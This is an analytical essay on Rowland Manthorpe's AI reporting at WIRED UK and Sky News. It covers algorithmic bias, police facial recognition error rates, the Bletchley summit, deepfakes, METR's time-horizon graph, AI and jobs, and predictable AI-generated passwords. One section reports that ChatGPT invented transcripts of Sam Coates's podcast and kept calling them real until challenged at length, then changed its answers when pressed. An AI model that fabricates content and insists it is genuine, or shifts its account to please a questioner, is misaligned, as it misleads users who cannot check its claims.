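# Rowland Manthorpe's reporting on AI and UK AI safety policy

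## From WIRED to Sky News: reporting on algorithms before ChatGPT

Rowland Manthorpe covers artificial intelligence (AI) as technology correspondent at Sky News, a British broadcaster. He was previously senior editor at WIRED UK, a technology magazine. When he started at WIRED, stories about AI were usually about algorithms that ranked, sorted or matched people, and whether they did so accurately and fairly. In 2023 he turned to chatbots and the British government's AI safety policy.

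Manthorpe began as a freelance writer for the Guardian, the Observer, the Sunday Telegraph and The Atlantic, according to TV Newsroom, a website about British television news. He joined WIRED UK as associate editor in October 2015, became senior editor in January 2018 and left for Sky that August. His speaker biography for the festival SXSW London credits him with exclusive stories about Google and Facebook at WIRED, and with launching the magazine's first politics section. He had already worked in policy, and in 2006 he won the Ben Pimlott Prize for political writing. He has also co-written a novel. In June 2026 the organisers of London Tech Week, an industry conference, described his job at Sky with the words "he covers AI".

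### Why his views have to come from his framing

British broadcasting rules leave a news reporter little room to give opinions on AI policy. Ofcom (2019), the regulator, requires all broadcast news to show due impartiality, which means favouring no side, to a degree that suits the subject and the programme. Broadcasters need not give every argument equal time. Ofcom lets some presenters air their own views on political controversies and public policy, but rule 5.9 excludes reporters in news programmes. The rules cover television and radio, but much of Manthorpe's work that can still be found is text on a website. Jonathan Levy, the managing director of Sky News, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The future of news* (2024) inquiry that Sky expects its journalists to behave the same way online, which he called "an unregulated space".

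The remaining evidence is framing, meaning a report's choices of subject, source, comparison and emphasis. This is weaker evidence than a stated opinion. Editors help decide which stories run and under what headlines, and a reporter may cover a danger because it is in the news that week without thinking it the most serious one.

It is also unclear whether Manthorpe wrote two of the early stories about algorithms, WIRED UK's on a beauty contest in 2017 and Sky's on police cameras in 2019. He worked for each outlet at the time, but the stored copies carry no byline. The stories are good evidence of how the newsrooms around him handled AI before ChatGPT, but only a rough guide to his own approach.

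### A beauty contest with algorithms for judges

Beauty.AI was an online contest run by Youth Laboratories. Programmers entered algorithms for judging faces, members of the public entered selfies, and the winning algorithm chose the winning selfies. The algorithms assessed features such as symmetry, blemishes, wrinkles, apparent age, and resemblance to actors and models. The second contest had 44 winners, one of whom had dark skin.

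The complaint that followed was about algorithmic bias, which is when a computer system gives systematically worse or unfair results for some groups of people. This can happen without anyone intending it. If an algorithm learns from photographs that nearly all show pale faces, it has little information about dark ones. Comparing faces with those of actors and models also introduces the tastes of whoever cast them.

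One dark-skinned winner in 44 (2.3%) looks damning, but how damning depends on the share of entrants who had dark skin, which is missing. An even-handed judge would have picked about one dark-skinned winner if that share was 2%, and about nine if it was 20%.

Youth Laboratories postponed its third contest after the criticism and promised to check the submitted algorithms for discrimination, according to Cosmetics Business' *‘Racist’ result of robot-judged Beauty.AI contest causes uproar*. WIRED UK covered the story in 2017, when the contest was about to return. It reported that the organisers had promised to test for bias, and that people on their list of advisers had not known of the new contest or backed it. The second finding is more useful because an outsider can easily check whether an adviser has agreed to advise, but can hardly check a promise about a test that has yet to take place.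 It also helps readers judge how far to trust that promise, though it doesn't show whether the new algorithm would have judged any better than the old.

The organisers could have fed the algorithm pairs of portraits that differed only in skin tone and compared the scores. That would have exposed a disparity, but it could not have shown which face ought to win, because a beauty contest has no correct result. Police facial recognition does have one, since the person in front of the camera either is or is not the person on the list, and an officer can find out by asking for identification.

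### Four alerts in five, or one face in 1,000

Live facial recognition is software that compares faces passing a camera with a police watchlist and flags possible matches. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, ran ten trials of it between 2016 and 2019. Two University of Essex academics watched the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) presents their findings, which reached the public in July 2019 through Sky News and The Guardian. Verdict, a technology news site, credits the two outlets with reporting them first.

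The researchers joined officers in the control rooms. When the software raised an alert, the officers compared the camera image with the watchlist photograph and decided whether the match looked credible. If it did, they sent colleagues in the street to stop the person and check their identity.

Over the six trials, the software raised 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray set aside three that came before the street teams were in place and one repeat match of the same person, which left 42. Officers dismissed 16 of these in the control room. They tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26 but failed four times, usually because the person had disappeared into a crowd. Of the 22 people they did stop, the software had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight.

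Eight of the 42 matches (19%) were confirmed as correct, so 34 (81%) were not. Other outlets quickly repeated the 81% figure, and some turned it into a stronger claim. Thompson (2019) wrote in the police trade magazine article *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that four out of five people identified as possible suspects "were innocent". Fussey and Murray had warned against that reading in a footnote. Eight matches were *verifiably* correct, but nobody checked the identity of the 20 people whom the officers dismissed or lost.

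The software was wrong between 33% of the time, if all 20 of those alerts were true matches and only the 14 proven errors count, and 81%, if all 20 were false. The real figure is probably nearer the top of that range, since some mismatches are obvious from age, sex or race. If the officers were right about all 16 alerts they dismissed, at least 30 of the 42 were wrong, or 71%. But their judgement deserves some suspicion too, because they had thought the 14 wrong matches credible enough to act on.

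The same trials therefore yield several "error rates", depending on what one counts as an error and what one divides it by.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts not confirmed as correct | 34 of 42 | 81% |
| Completed stops that found the wrong person | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Alerts that officers dismissed on screen | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Alerts proven wrong by an identity check | 14 of 42 | 33% |

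The third row uses researchers' definition from a similar trial in South Wales, which counted an alert as false if the operator rejected it. Under that definition, the 14 people whom officers wrongly stopped in London do not count as errors.

The Metropolitan Police's figure of about one error in 1,000 does not fit in the table because the force divided false alerts by all the faces scanned, including the thousands that set off no alert. Dividing by alerts gives a much higher rate, as one of the Romford trials shows. On 14 February 2019 the software raised 16 alerts there, and officers confirmed three. The cameras detected 10,100 people in six and three-quarter hours, according to *Face Recognition* (2024), a paper on when police use of such systems is proportionate. If the other 13 alerts are counted as errors, the error rate is 81% of alerts (13 in 16) but 0.13% of faces (13 in 10,100,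 or about one in 780).

Both calculations are right. They differ so much because very few people in a crowd are on the watchlist. If *N* people are not on the list, the software has a chance *f* of wrongly flagging each of them, and it makes *h* correct alerts, then the share of alerts that are wrong is *fN* / (*fN* + *h*). With 10,000 such passers-by and a false-alert rate of one in 1,000, the software flags ten people by mistake. If three wanted people also walk past and it catches all three, police receive 13 alerts, and ten of them, or 77%, identify the wrong person, even though the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the people not on the list.

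Which figure a reporter leads with shapes the story. The police figure measures how likely the cameras are to flag a shopper in Romford by mistake. The Essex figure is closer to what an officer needs to know before stopping her, which is how reliable an alert is. That seems to me more relevant to a story about police stopping people in the street, though the words "not confirmed" should have appeared alongside the 81%. Neither figure counts the wanted people who walked past unnoticed. To monitor performance, the police kept a second list with the faces of officers and technical staff.

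The force disputed the findings publicly. Fussey and Murray had already sent it a draft, offered to correct factual errors and given it a right of reply, which it chose not to use. The academics say their funding came from outside the force, through a research council project on human rights and big data, although Tony Thompson's article says the police commissioned the study.

The researchers' main conclusion was about the law. No legislation explicitly authorised the police to use the technology, and they thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. They also objected to the watchlists. "Wanted" could mean wanted by a court or merely wanted for questioning, and some records were out of date. On occasion the software correctly flagged someone over a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested the person for something more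 minor. A count of correct matches would include such a case as a success. All of these objections would apply even if the software were perfectly accurate, so an account of the study that gives only the 81% figure leaves out its main conclusion.

The Sky exclusive resembles the Beauty.AI story. In both, a system already in use misjudges people, outsiders who checked it provide the evidence, and an identifiable organisation has to answer for it. Neither story depends on what AI might be able to do in future.

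The software has since improved a great deal, by the police's own count. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and reported ten false alerts and 962 arrests, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. At a rate of one false alert per 1,000 faces, that many scans would have produced more than 3,000. If each arrest began with an alert, false alerts were at most about 1% of all alerts, which is also a large improvement.

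Eight of those ten false alerts concerned black people, which again raises the question of bias. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the scanned faces belonged to black people. If half did, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten about 5% of the time, but if a quarter did, it would do so only about 0.04% of the time.

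A low error rate is also little comfort to a person who is misidentified. In February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that supports young people affected by violence, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he would not give fingerprints, according to the press summary of the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

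He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, lost that case in April 2026. Two judges held that the force's September 2024 policy was lawful but did not rule on earlier ones. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that the decision was set for appeal. In November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised a specific law on police facial recognition and an independent watchdog.

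## ChatGPT, the Bletchley summit and the AI Security Institute, 2023 to October 2025

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it changed what most people in Britain meant by AI. Anyone could use it, and it was the best-known example of generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or code. Manthorpe was Sky's technology correspondent throughout the boom that followed. But no report by him has been found on ChatGPT and the boom, the government's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, deepfakes in the 2024 general election, or the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests AI models.

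This is poor evidence that he ignored them. Much of what a television correspondent says goes out live and leaves no text to search, and copies of Sky's written stories on other websites can omit the reporter's name. One repost of a Sky report on election deepfakes has a blank byline, and only a caption about "Tamara Cohen's voice" indicates who wrote it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists a Sky story from October 2023 without naming a reporter.

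Other Sky journalists covered technology alongside Manthorpe. TV Newsroom lists Arthi Nachiappan as a second technology correspondent. When the Sky News Daily podcast discussed Meta's decision to drop third-party fact-checking in January 2025, its guests were Tom Clarke, the science and technology editor, and Mickey Carroll from his team, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Sky News Daily*. Their stories can't substitute for Manthorpe's, but they show which dangers Sky presented to its audience while he worked there.

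### A robot in the newsroom

In July 2023 Sky built an AI news reporter to test whether generative AI could do a journalist's job. Clarke ran the experiment with Kris Fagerlie, a Norwegian YouTuber and coder, using ChatGPT and other publicly available software, according to Sky (2023). Hanna Schnitzer, a producer, recorded herself speaking in front of a chroma-key screen, which allows the background to be replaced. The Desk's *Sky News experiments with AI-powered “reporter”* (2023) reported that a Sky spokesperson confirmed the aim was to see if such tools could one day replace real journalists.

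The software pitched eight story ideas within 20 minutes. That is quick, but newsrooms are rarely short of ideas, and an editor would want to know how many of the eight were new and how many would hold up after a few phone calls. Sky concluded that AI journalism needs human intervention to uphold ethical standards. That may well be right, but the people running the test worked in a newsroom and had a stake in the answer. A fairer trial would have given a human reporter the same 20 minutes and had an editor judge both sets of pitches without knowing whose they were.

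The first danger in this story was to jobs, a subject Manthorpe took up in late 2025. Clarke and Fagerlie explained the experiment on Sky News' *Could AI make this podcast?*, alongside Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford academic who studies AI and work. Frey discussed how AI could change the tasks people do in their jobs, which is a different question from whether it will replace them, since a reporter can stop transcribing interviews and still keep the job.

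Clarke was also interviewed for Sky News' *Is AI becoming too clever?*, an episode about the government's new approach to regulating AI. The other interviewee was Catherine Breslin, a machine learning scientist who helped develop Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The episode was billed as covering AI's benefits and pitfalls, how far it had come in a few years, and whether people could keep it under control.

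### What 671 headlines can show

That gap between title and contents is a problem for the best available comparison with the rest of the British media. In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins collected 671 UK news headlines about AI and ChatGPT from January to May 2023. They used inductive thematic analysis, which means they labelled what they found and grouped the labels into themes, instead of sorting the headlines into categories fixed beforehand. Agenda-setting theory and framing theory guided their reading. Agenda-setting theory holds that the media influence which issues the public thinks about by giving some more attention than others. Framing theory is about how the way an issue is presented affects what people make of it.

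The two researchers found a complex and "at times paradoxical" portrayal, in which headlines alternated between AI's promise for solving society's problems and warnings of its dangers.

I'm not sure "paradoxical" is the right word. If one newspaper reports that AI could help find a new antibiotic and another that it could help write malicious software, both can be correct. A paradox would need the same outlet, or better, the same reporter, to make claims that cannot both be true. Pooling hundreds of headlines makes it hard to tell whether the press is confused or the technology is good for some things and bad for others.

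Headlines also omit most of an article's framing. They rarely identify a reporter's sources or show whether the article includes an objection to a frightening claim. A researcher who saw only the title *Is AI becoming too clever?* might well classify the episode as being about danger, while one who had listened to it might classify it as being about regulation. And a study of headlines cannot establish what readers came to believe, which would require asking them.

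The study provides a rough baseline for judging Manthorpe's reporting. British audiences in early 2023 were probably already seeing both hopeful and alarming stories about AI, so a reporter who later combined the two would not have been unusual. But the sample ends in May 2023, before Clarke's robot and the summit, so it cannot be used to tell whether the balance changed afterwards.

### Bletchley and the Musk interview

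The UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the attending countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised AI's opportunities and risks. It also recognised the need to work together on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the declaration a landmark agreement.

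*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explained that the government had deliberately limited the summit to frontier models, meaning broad, adaptable models at the edge of research. The police cameras and Beauty.AI algorithms in Manthorpe's early work were not frontier models. A reporter who had spent years on such systems would have had to change subject to cover Bletchley, whatever he privately thought the greatest danger was. The change in Manthorpe's subject between 2019 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence that he changed his mind.

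CSIS also judged that the summit had brought long-term risks to the front of the discussion. That fairly describes the emphasis, but the delegates also discussed risks other than human extinction. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a record of the first day's discussions, the first roundtable was about misuse, which is when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. It covered recent models as well as future ones. People can worry about misuse without believing that AI will escape human control.

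A week later the government told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that AI was developing at "an unprecedented speed" and that Britain could seize its benefits only if it tackled the risks. The statement treated safety as necessary for growth, which suited a government that wanted both. It left out cases where the two conflict, such as when testing delays a profitable model.

After the summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spent 40 minutes at Lancaster House in London interviewing Elon Musk, who had founded an AI company that year. Sam Coates, Sky's deputy political editor, called it "one of the maddest events I've ever covered" and complained of softball questions, according to The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*. The Guardian compared Sunak to an "eager chatshow host".

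Coates's complaint was about power and scrutiny. Even if Musk were right about every danger he described, it would still be odd for the head of a government to flatter a man whose companies that government might have to regulate. This complaint is closer to the early stories about algorithms than the summit's agenda was.

### Deepfakes before the 2024 election

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. In a prominent British case, an audio clip purporting to catch the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, swearing at his staff appeared on X on 8 October 2023, the first day of his party's conference. The Sky story in the AI Incident Database called the clip deepfake audio in its headline but "deepfake videos" in its first sentence, and said the clip underlined the threat from AI in UK politics.

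Three days later, when the clip had more than 1.5 million views, *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing…* (2023), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, found nothing to suggest it was genuine. Labour sources and Conservative MPs both said it was fake, and the account that shared it had a history of unevidenced claims about Starmer. But Full Fact was more careful about how the clip was made. It did not know for sure that AI had produced it, because a good impressionist with a phone could have made something similar.

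Whether the recording was made by AI or an impressionist hardly matters to a voter, since the words are false either way, but it matters a lot for AI policy. Rules on voice-cloning software would not stop an impressionist, so a report that uses a fake as evidence of the threat from AI needs to establish that AI made it. Sky was probably right that the recording was fake, but its account of how the recording was made went beyond the evidence.

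Tamara Cohen's report on the coming election survives in that repost without a byline. For it, she had her own voice cloned. Mike Narouei of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for tighter controls on AI, recorded her talking for about 15 seconds about her toast, her coffee and her journey to his office. Within seconds, free software produced a copy of her voice reading words she had written but never spoken. Her story led with the risk of disinformation. The demonstration was persuasive evidence that audio deepfakes had become cheap and easy to make, but it could not show that they change votes.

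Her main expert, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said audio worried him more than video, because expensive video fakes could be less effective and easier to debunk. His chief example was a January 2024 call in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay at home for the primary. People heard it alone, with nobody there to say it sounded wrong. Martin also warned against hyping deepfakes when they had not yet done mass electoral damage. Polly Curtis, chief executive of the think tank Demos, wanted the parties to agree not to create or amplify generative AI content and to label it when they used it.

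Cohen's other foreign example was weaker. She described a fake recording in Slovakia in 2023, in which a candidate seemed to claim he had rigged the election, and said he then lost heavily to a pro-Russian opponent. The report called the election presidential, but it was parliamentary. More importantly, the recording may not have caused his defeat.

The election on 4 July 2024 had fewer deepfakes than politicians, industry groups and the media had expected, according to UKTN's *Did AI deepfakes actually impact the general election?* (2024). A rumour that a Reform UK candidate was AI-generated turned out to be false. In *The threat to democracy that wasn't?*, McLoughlin (2024) sorted the campaign's synthetic media into four types. The same academic collection includes Helen Margetts's chapter "The AI election that wasn't – yet".

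There were still some real cases. A network of accounts on X made and shared doctored clips of politicians. In one, Labour's Wes Streeting seemed to call fellow politician Diane Abbott a "silly woman". The accounts then posted misleading comments under the clips to make them look authentic, as the BBC reported in *Labour’s Wes Streeting among victims of deepfake smear network on X*. The comments may have mattered as much as the software, since a viewer who doubts a clip often checks whether other people believe it.

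Martin's caution has proved more justified than the predictions of an "AI election", but his own example leaves me with one reservation. Journalists and academics can find a fake on X because it is public. Cloned-voice calls to home telephones are much harder to count, so a low tally of public clips does not rule out that such calls played a part in Britain in 2024, though there is no sign that they did.

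### The institute changes its name

At the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI), saying the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

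The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science and technology laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. It objected on security grounds, arguing that frontier models have inherent cyber vulnerabilities, so putting them into national security systems could create threats as well as counter them. On this view, the government was worrying about what enemies might do with AI and paying too little attention to what could go wrong with its own systems.

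### ChatGPT invents a podcast

By the summer of 2025 Sky's political desk was using AI as well as reporting on it. On 4 June Coates explained on the Sky News Daily how he had used AI to predict the chancellor's spending decisions. Two days later, Sky reported that ChatGPT had been fabricating entire transcripts of Politics at Sam and Anne's, the podcast he co-presents. When he challenged it, its replies continued to describe the transcripts as real until he had pressed it at length.

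Coates was unusually well placed to catch the error because he knew what he had said. Most people ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, and someone asking about a stranger's podcast would have had no particular reason to doubt a fluent transcript.

On 9 June Coates (2025), in *Can we trust ChatGPT despite it 'hallucinating' answers?*, compared his experience with OpenAI's internal tests. In those tests, the company's o3 model "hallucinated", or gave untrue answers, to 33% of questions about publicly available facts, and the smaller o4-mini did so for 48%. These error rates apply to that kind of question, not to everything people asked ChatGPT.

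The weakest part of the article is the interview with ChatGPT. Asked in writing why it was making more mistakes, the chatbot gave four reasons, including that its GPT-4o model sounded more fluent and hedged less. But the test results were for different models, o3 and o4-mini, so the explanation does not account for the figures beside it. In the interview the chatbot first said that things were improving, then agreed that they were getting worse after Coates insisted it look at the statistics. This shows how readily it changed its answer but does not independently confirm the second answer, and Coates himself wrote that he did not know whether to trust its explanation.

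Coates was less hesitant about his overall view, writing that AI was "a tremendous tool" but that it was too early to take it on trust. A Sky political journalist could evidently give his own verdict on AI in an article on a news site, despite the rules on due impartiality in broadcasts. Those rules therefore cannot fully explain any lack of opinion in Manthorpe's written work, and there is good reason to treat any judgements Manthorpe does offer there as his own. In *Bigger than COVID?*, published on 29 November 2025, Manthorpe (2025) made much the same complaint as Coates about systems that "make things up", under a headline about how huge AI was going to be. It is the earliest Sky report on AI found with his byline.

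## The pace of AI, jobs and the economy: reporting from November 2025

Manthorpe opened *Bigger than COVID?* by writing that AI was getting "very good, very fast", but that the systems could also be "quite useless". He called them "brilliant as toys but incompetent as assistants". To work out how big a change this was, he interviewed one person, Marc Warner, a former physicist who runs the British technology company Faculty.

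The argument starts with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Google's Gemini 3 had broken records on them the week before, but Manthorpe thought them too narrow to be fully reliable guides. Warner looked instead at the overall trend, which he called "a very strong exponential". Exponential growth looks harmless until late ("Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything", as he put it) and had caught governments unprepared in the pandemic, so Britain needed a plan for AI.

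The argument is weakest where it moves from benchmarks to the trend. The graph Warner was looking at comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and is itself based on a benchmark of software tasks. It plots years of results, which show how fast models have improved at those tasks but not at other kinds of work. Manthorpe partly conceded this near the end, warning that the data was "hard to generalise from" because it covered only software development and only a 50% chance of success. But the headline, which an editor may have written, referred to "the graph that explains why AI is going to be so huge".

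Warner's claim was more qualified than the headline. He said AI would be "way bigger than COVID" if its growth continued and if it was good at as many things as it appeared to be. METR's graph provides evidence about whether that growth will continue, but very little about how many things AI is good at.

### What the graph measures

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for humans. The METR time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long a model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster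 than people.

If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's 50% horizon is *h*, the fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *b* sets how steeply success falls with length. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)ᵇ must equal 1/4. So as long as *b* stays the same, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% one and doubles at the same pace. METR finds the two trends very similar. Manthorpe's 50% caveat therefore affects estimates of how far AI has got, but not of how fast it is improving. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, it is two doublings behind, or 14 months at the pace Warner described.

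The software caveat matters more. METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the human testers start with no prior context, as a new employee would. Most jobs are messier. METR found that AI agents, meaning models that can take actions on a computer, did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. It also found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different horizons. That gives Warner some support, though AI could be improving just as quickly in another field and still be years behind its level in coding.

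### Five years of doubling

Manthorpe reported that AI was "doubling capacity every seven months" and that Warner thought at least five more years of this likely. "Capacity" is a loose term for the length of task AI can complete. Five years at that pace is about 8.6 doublings, or a roughly 380-fold increase. The best model METR had measured by November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 173 minutes. A 380-fold increase would raise that to about 1,100 hours, or 27 weeks of full-time work for one person, by late 2030.

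Manthorpe left this sum out, and its result depends heavily on the doubling time. Two months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The long-run doubling time was still 196 days, which METR calls seven months although it is closer to six and a half, but the pace since 2023 had been much faster.

| Trend | Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Growth in task length |
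|---|---|---|---|
| Manthorpe's article | 7 months | 8.6 | 380 times |
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 9.3 | 640 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 13.9 | 16,000 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 20.5 | 1.5 million times |

Starting from 173 minutes, the last row leads to tasks that would take a person more than 2,000 years of full-time work, so nobody could time a human doing one. Even a 27-week task would be impractical to test this way. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. This kind of test could not confirm Warner's forecast, even if it turns out to be right.

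Warner expected progress to stop eventually, when training a model would take more energy than the planet has. Manthorpe gave no figures for energy use, so readers could not check whether that limit was two or five years away.

### Marc Warner, and who else might have been asked

Warner's authority in the article comes mostly from his role in the pandemic. In March 2020 Faculty was modelling patient data for the NHS, and he saw the virus doubling faster than the government appeared to realise. He contacted his brother Ben, a data scientist in Downing Street, and late on 12 March they explained the situation to Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser. Ten days later the country was in lockdown. Cummings later told MPs he thought thousands of people would have died without Marc Warner.

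That is good evidence that Warner can recognise exponential growth early, but much weaker evidence about AI. Epidemics grow by a known mechanism: each infected person infects others until too few are left to catch the disease. AI progress depends on companies continuing to find money, chips and ideas. When infections double, the number of patients also roughly doubles soon afterwards, but nobody knows how doubling AI's time horizon would affect a country.

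Matt Clifford, an investor who had advised the government on AI, made the same comparison. According to the Science and Media Museum's *How Britain can harness the AI revolution*, he also used METR's seven-month figure and called the curve "like Covid". He counted six more doublings before the next general election, enough to extend a two-hour task to a working month. Quoting him would not have given Manthorpe independent evidence, because both men were extrapolating from the same graph.

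Asked whether the government had a plan, Warner said it was "doing a decent job" in the short term, and praised its new sovereign AI fund and the AI Security Institute (AISI). The fund invests in AI and AISI investigates technical risks, so neither is a plan for the disruption he was predicting. Warner also runs a British AI company, which gives him an interest in public support for the industry. Manthorpe mentioned Faculty's NHS work but not whether it had other government contracts, including any with AISI. Readers would want to know that before giving Warner's praise much weight.

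A year later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI is used for real work inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR had warned in May that its test tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The gap is still a serious objection to reading the graph as a forecast for whole jobs. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which casts some doubt on the pace of progress the graph suggests.

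### The same graph, three months on

Manthorpe (2026) returned to METR's graph in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, published on 26 February 2026. This is the better article, largely because he interviewed Joel Becker, a member of METR's technical staff who works on the graph.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, achieved a record score. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first put the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected it to about 12. Understanding AI pointed out that even the lower figure was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. If time horizons doubled every seven months, the increase over those two months would have been about 22%.

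Manthorpe began with the excitement, reporting that one METR researcher had written to old college friends that the future would be "totally insane and chaotic". He also reused Warner's "nothing, nothing, nothing, everything", this time crediting it to an unnamed "UK tech entrepreneur and AI researcher". He then asked what the graph showed, and discussed the 50% caveat at far greater length than he had in November. He wrote that a business that relied on an AI completing a task half the time "wouldn't last very long".

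This misleadingly treats each task as a coin toss. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that learned which tasks were in the first group could give those to the model and leave the others to people. Manthorpe was still right that full automation was some way off.

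Becker told him that METR was "increasingly nervous about the measurements", mainly because it was running out of tasks hard enough to test the models. Later work has supported his concern. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

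So any single point on the graph is uncertain, but the slope is fairly certain. That counts against Manthorpe's claim that progress might be speeding up "but it could just as easily be slowing down". METR had already published a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, all shorter than the long-run figure of 196 days. A slowdown was possible, but the evidence made it less likely than a speed-up, and Becker told Manthorpe that progress was accelerating.

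Becker also said that AI could not yet improve itself, though it was probably speeding up the people who build it. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought forward to 2027 their forecast of when AI could replace a company's human researchers.

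METR next updated the graph in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends "and are getting harder to measure", much like Manthorpe's February headline. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

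A year later, the exponential trend Warner described has held. Recent progress has been faster than the seven-month figure, with a doubling time closer to four months. "Incompetent as assistants" is the most outdated claim, at least for programming, where agents now complete long pieces of work. Manthorpe's complaint still holds to some extent for open-ended work.

### Little sign of AI in the job figures

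The February article is also the only bylined report by Manthorpe found on AI and employment. He wrote that job statistics in Britain and America showed "little sign of any impact from AI", and that adverts for software engineers on the recruitment site Indeed were rising. Becker thought coders had a future, at least for a while, but warned that economic statistics lag by some months and that much of the progress in AI was very recent.

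Other British evidence looks gloomier. *AI and Employability*, a University of Bath presentation (Knocks, 2026), cited a King's College London study in which entry-level roles fell by 5.8% at firms more exposed to AI. Job postings in the most exposed occupations fell by 23.4%.

Both accounts can be true. If entry-level roles were a tenth of all jobs and exposed firms had a fifth of them, a 5.8% fall in entry-level roles at those firms would cut total employment by about 0.1%. That would be very hard to see in national figures, but a graduate looking for a first job might well notice it. Manthorpe's sentence was accurate about the totals, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that nobody had lost out yet.

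AI's effect on hiring is also hard to separate from other influences. The University of Bath's *Britain cannot upskill its way out of the youth jobs crisis* noted that some firms were holding back recruitment because of rising labour and other costs, while automation put pressure on some entry-level roles. METR's graph can't resolve the question because, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out, it does not measure how many jobs AI can displace.

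### Passwords, Moltbook and Mythos

Manthorpe's other reports from 2026 are mostly about security. *Are you using an AI-generated password?* (Manthorpe, 18 February 2026) reported exclusively that Irregular, an AI security company, had found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all produced highly predictable passwords. Sky verified the research. NDTV's *Using an AI-generated password?* says that when Irregular asked Claude for 50 passwords in one test, only 23 were unique. If a computer picked 12 characters at random from 90 symbols, the chance of even one repeat in 50 passwords would be less than one in a hundred billion billion. Language models are poorly suited to making passwords because they produce likely text, which is easier to guess. This fault already exists and readers could act on it at once, and the evidence for it is stronger than for anything in the COVID comparison.

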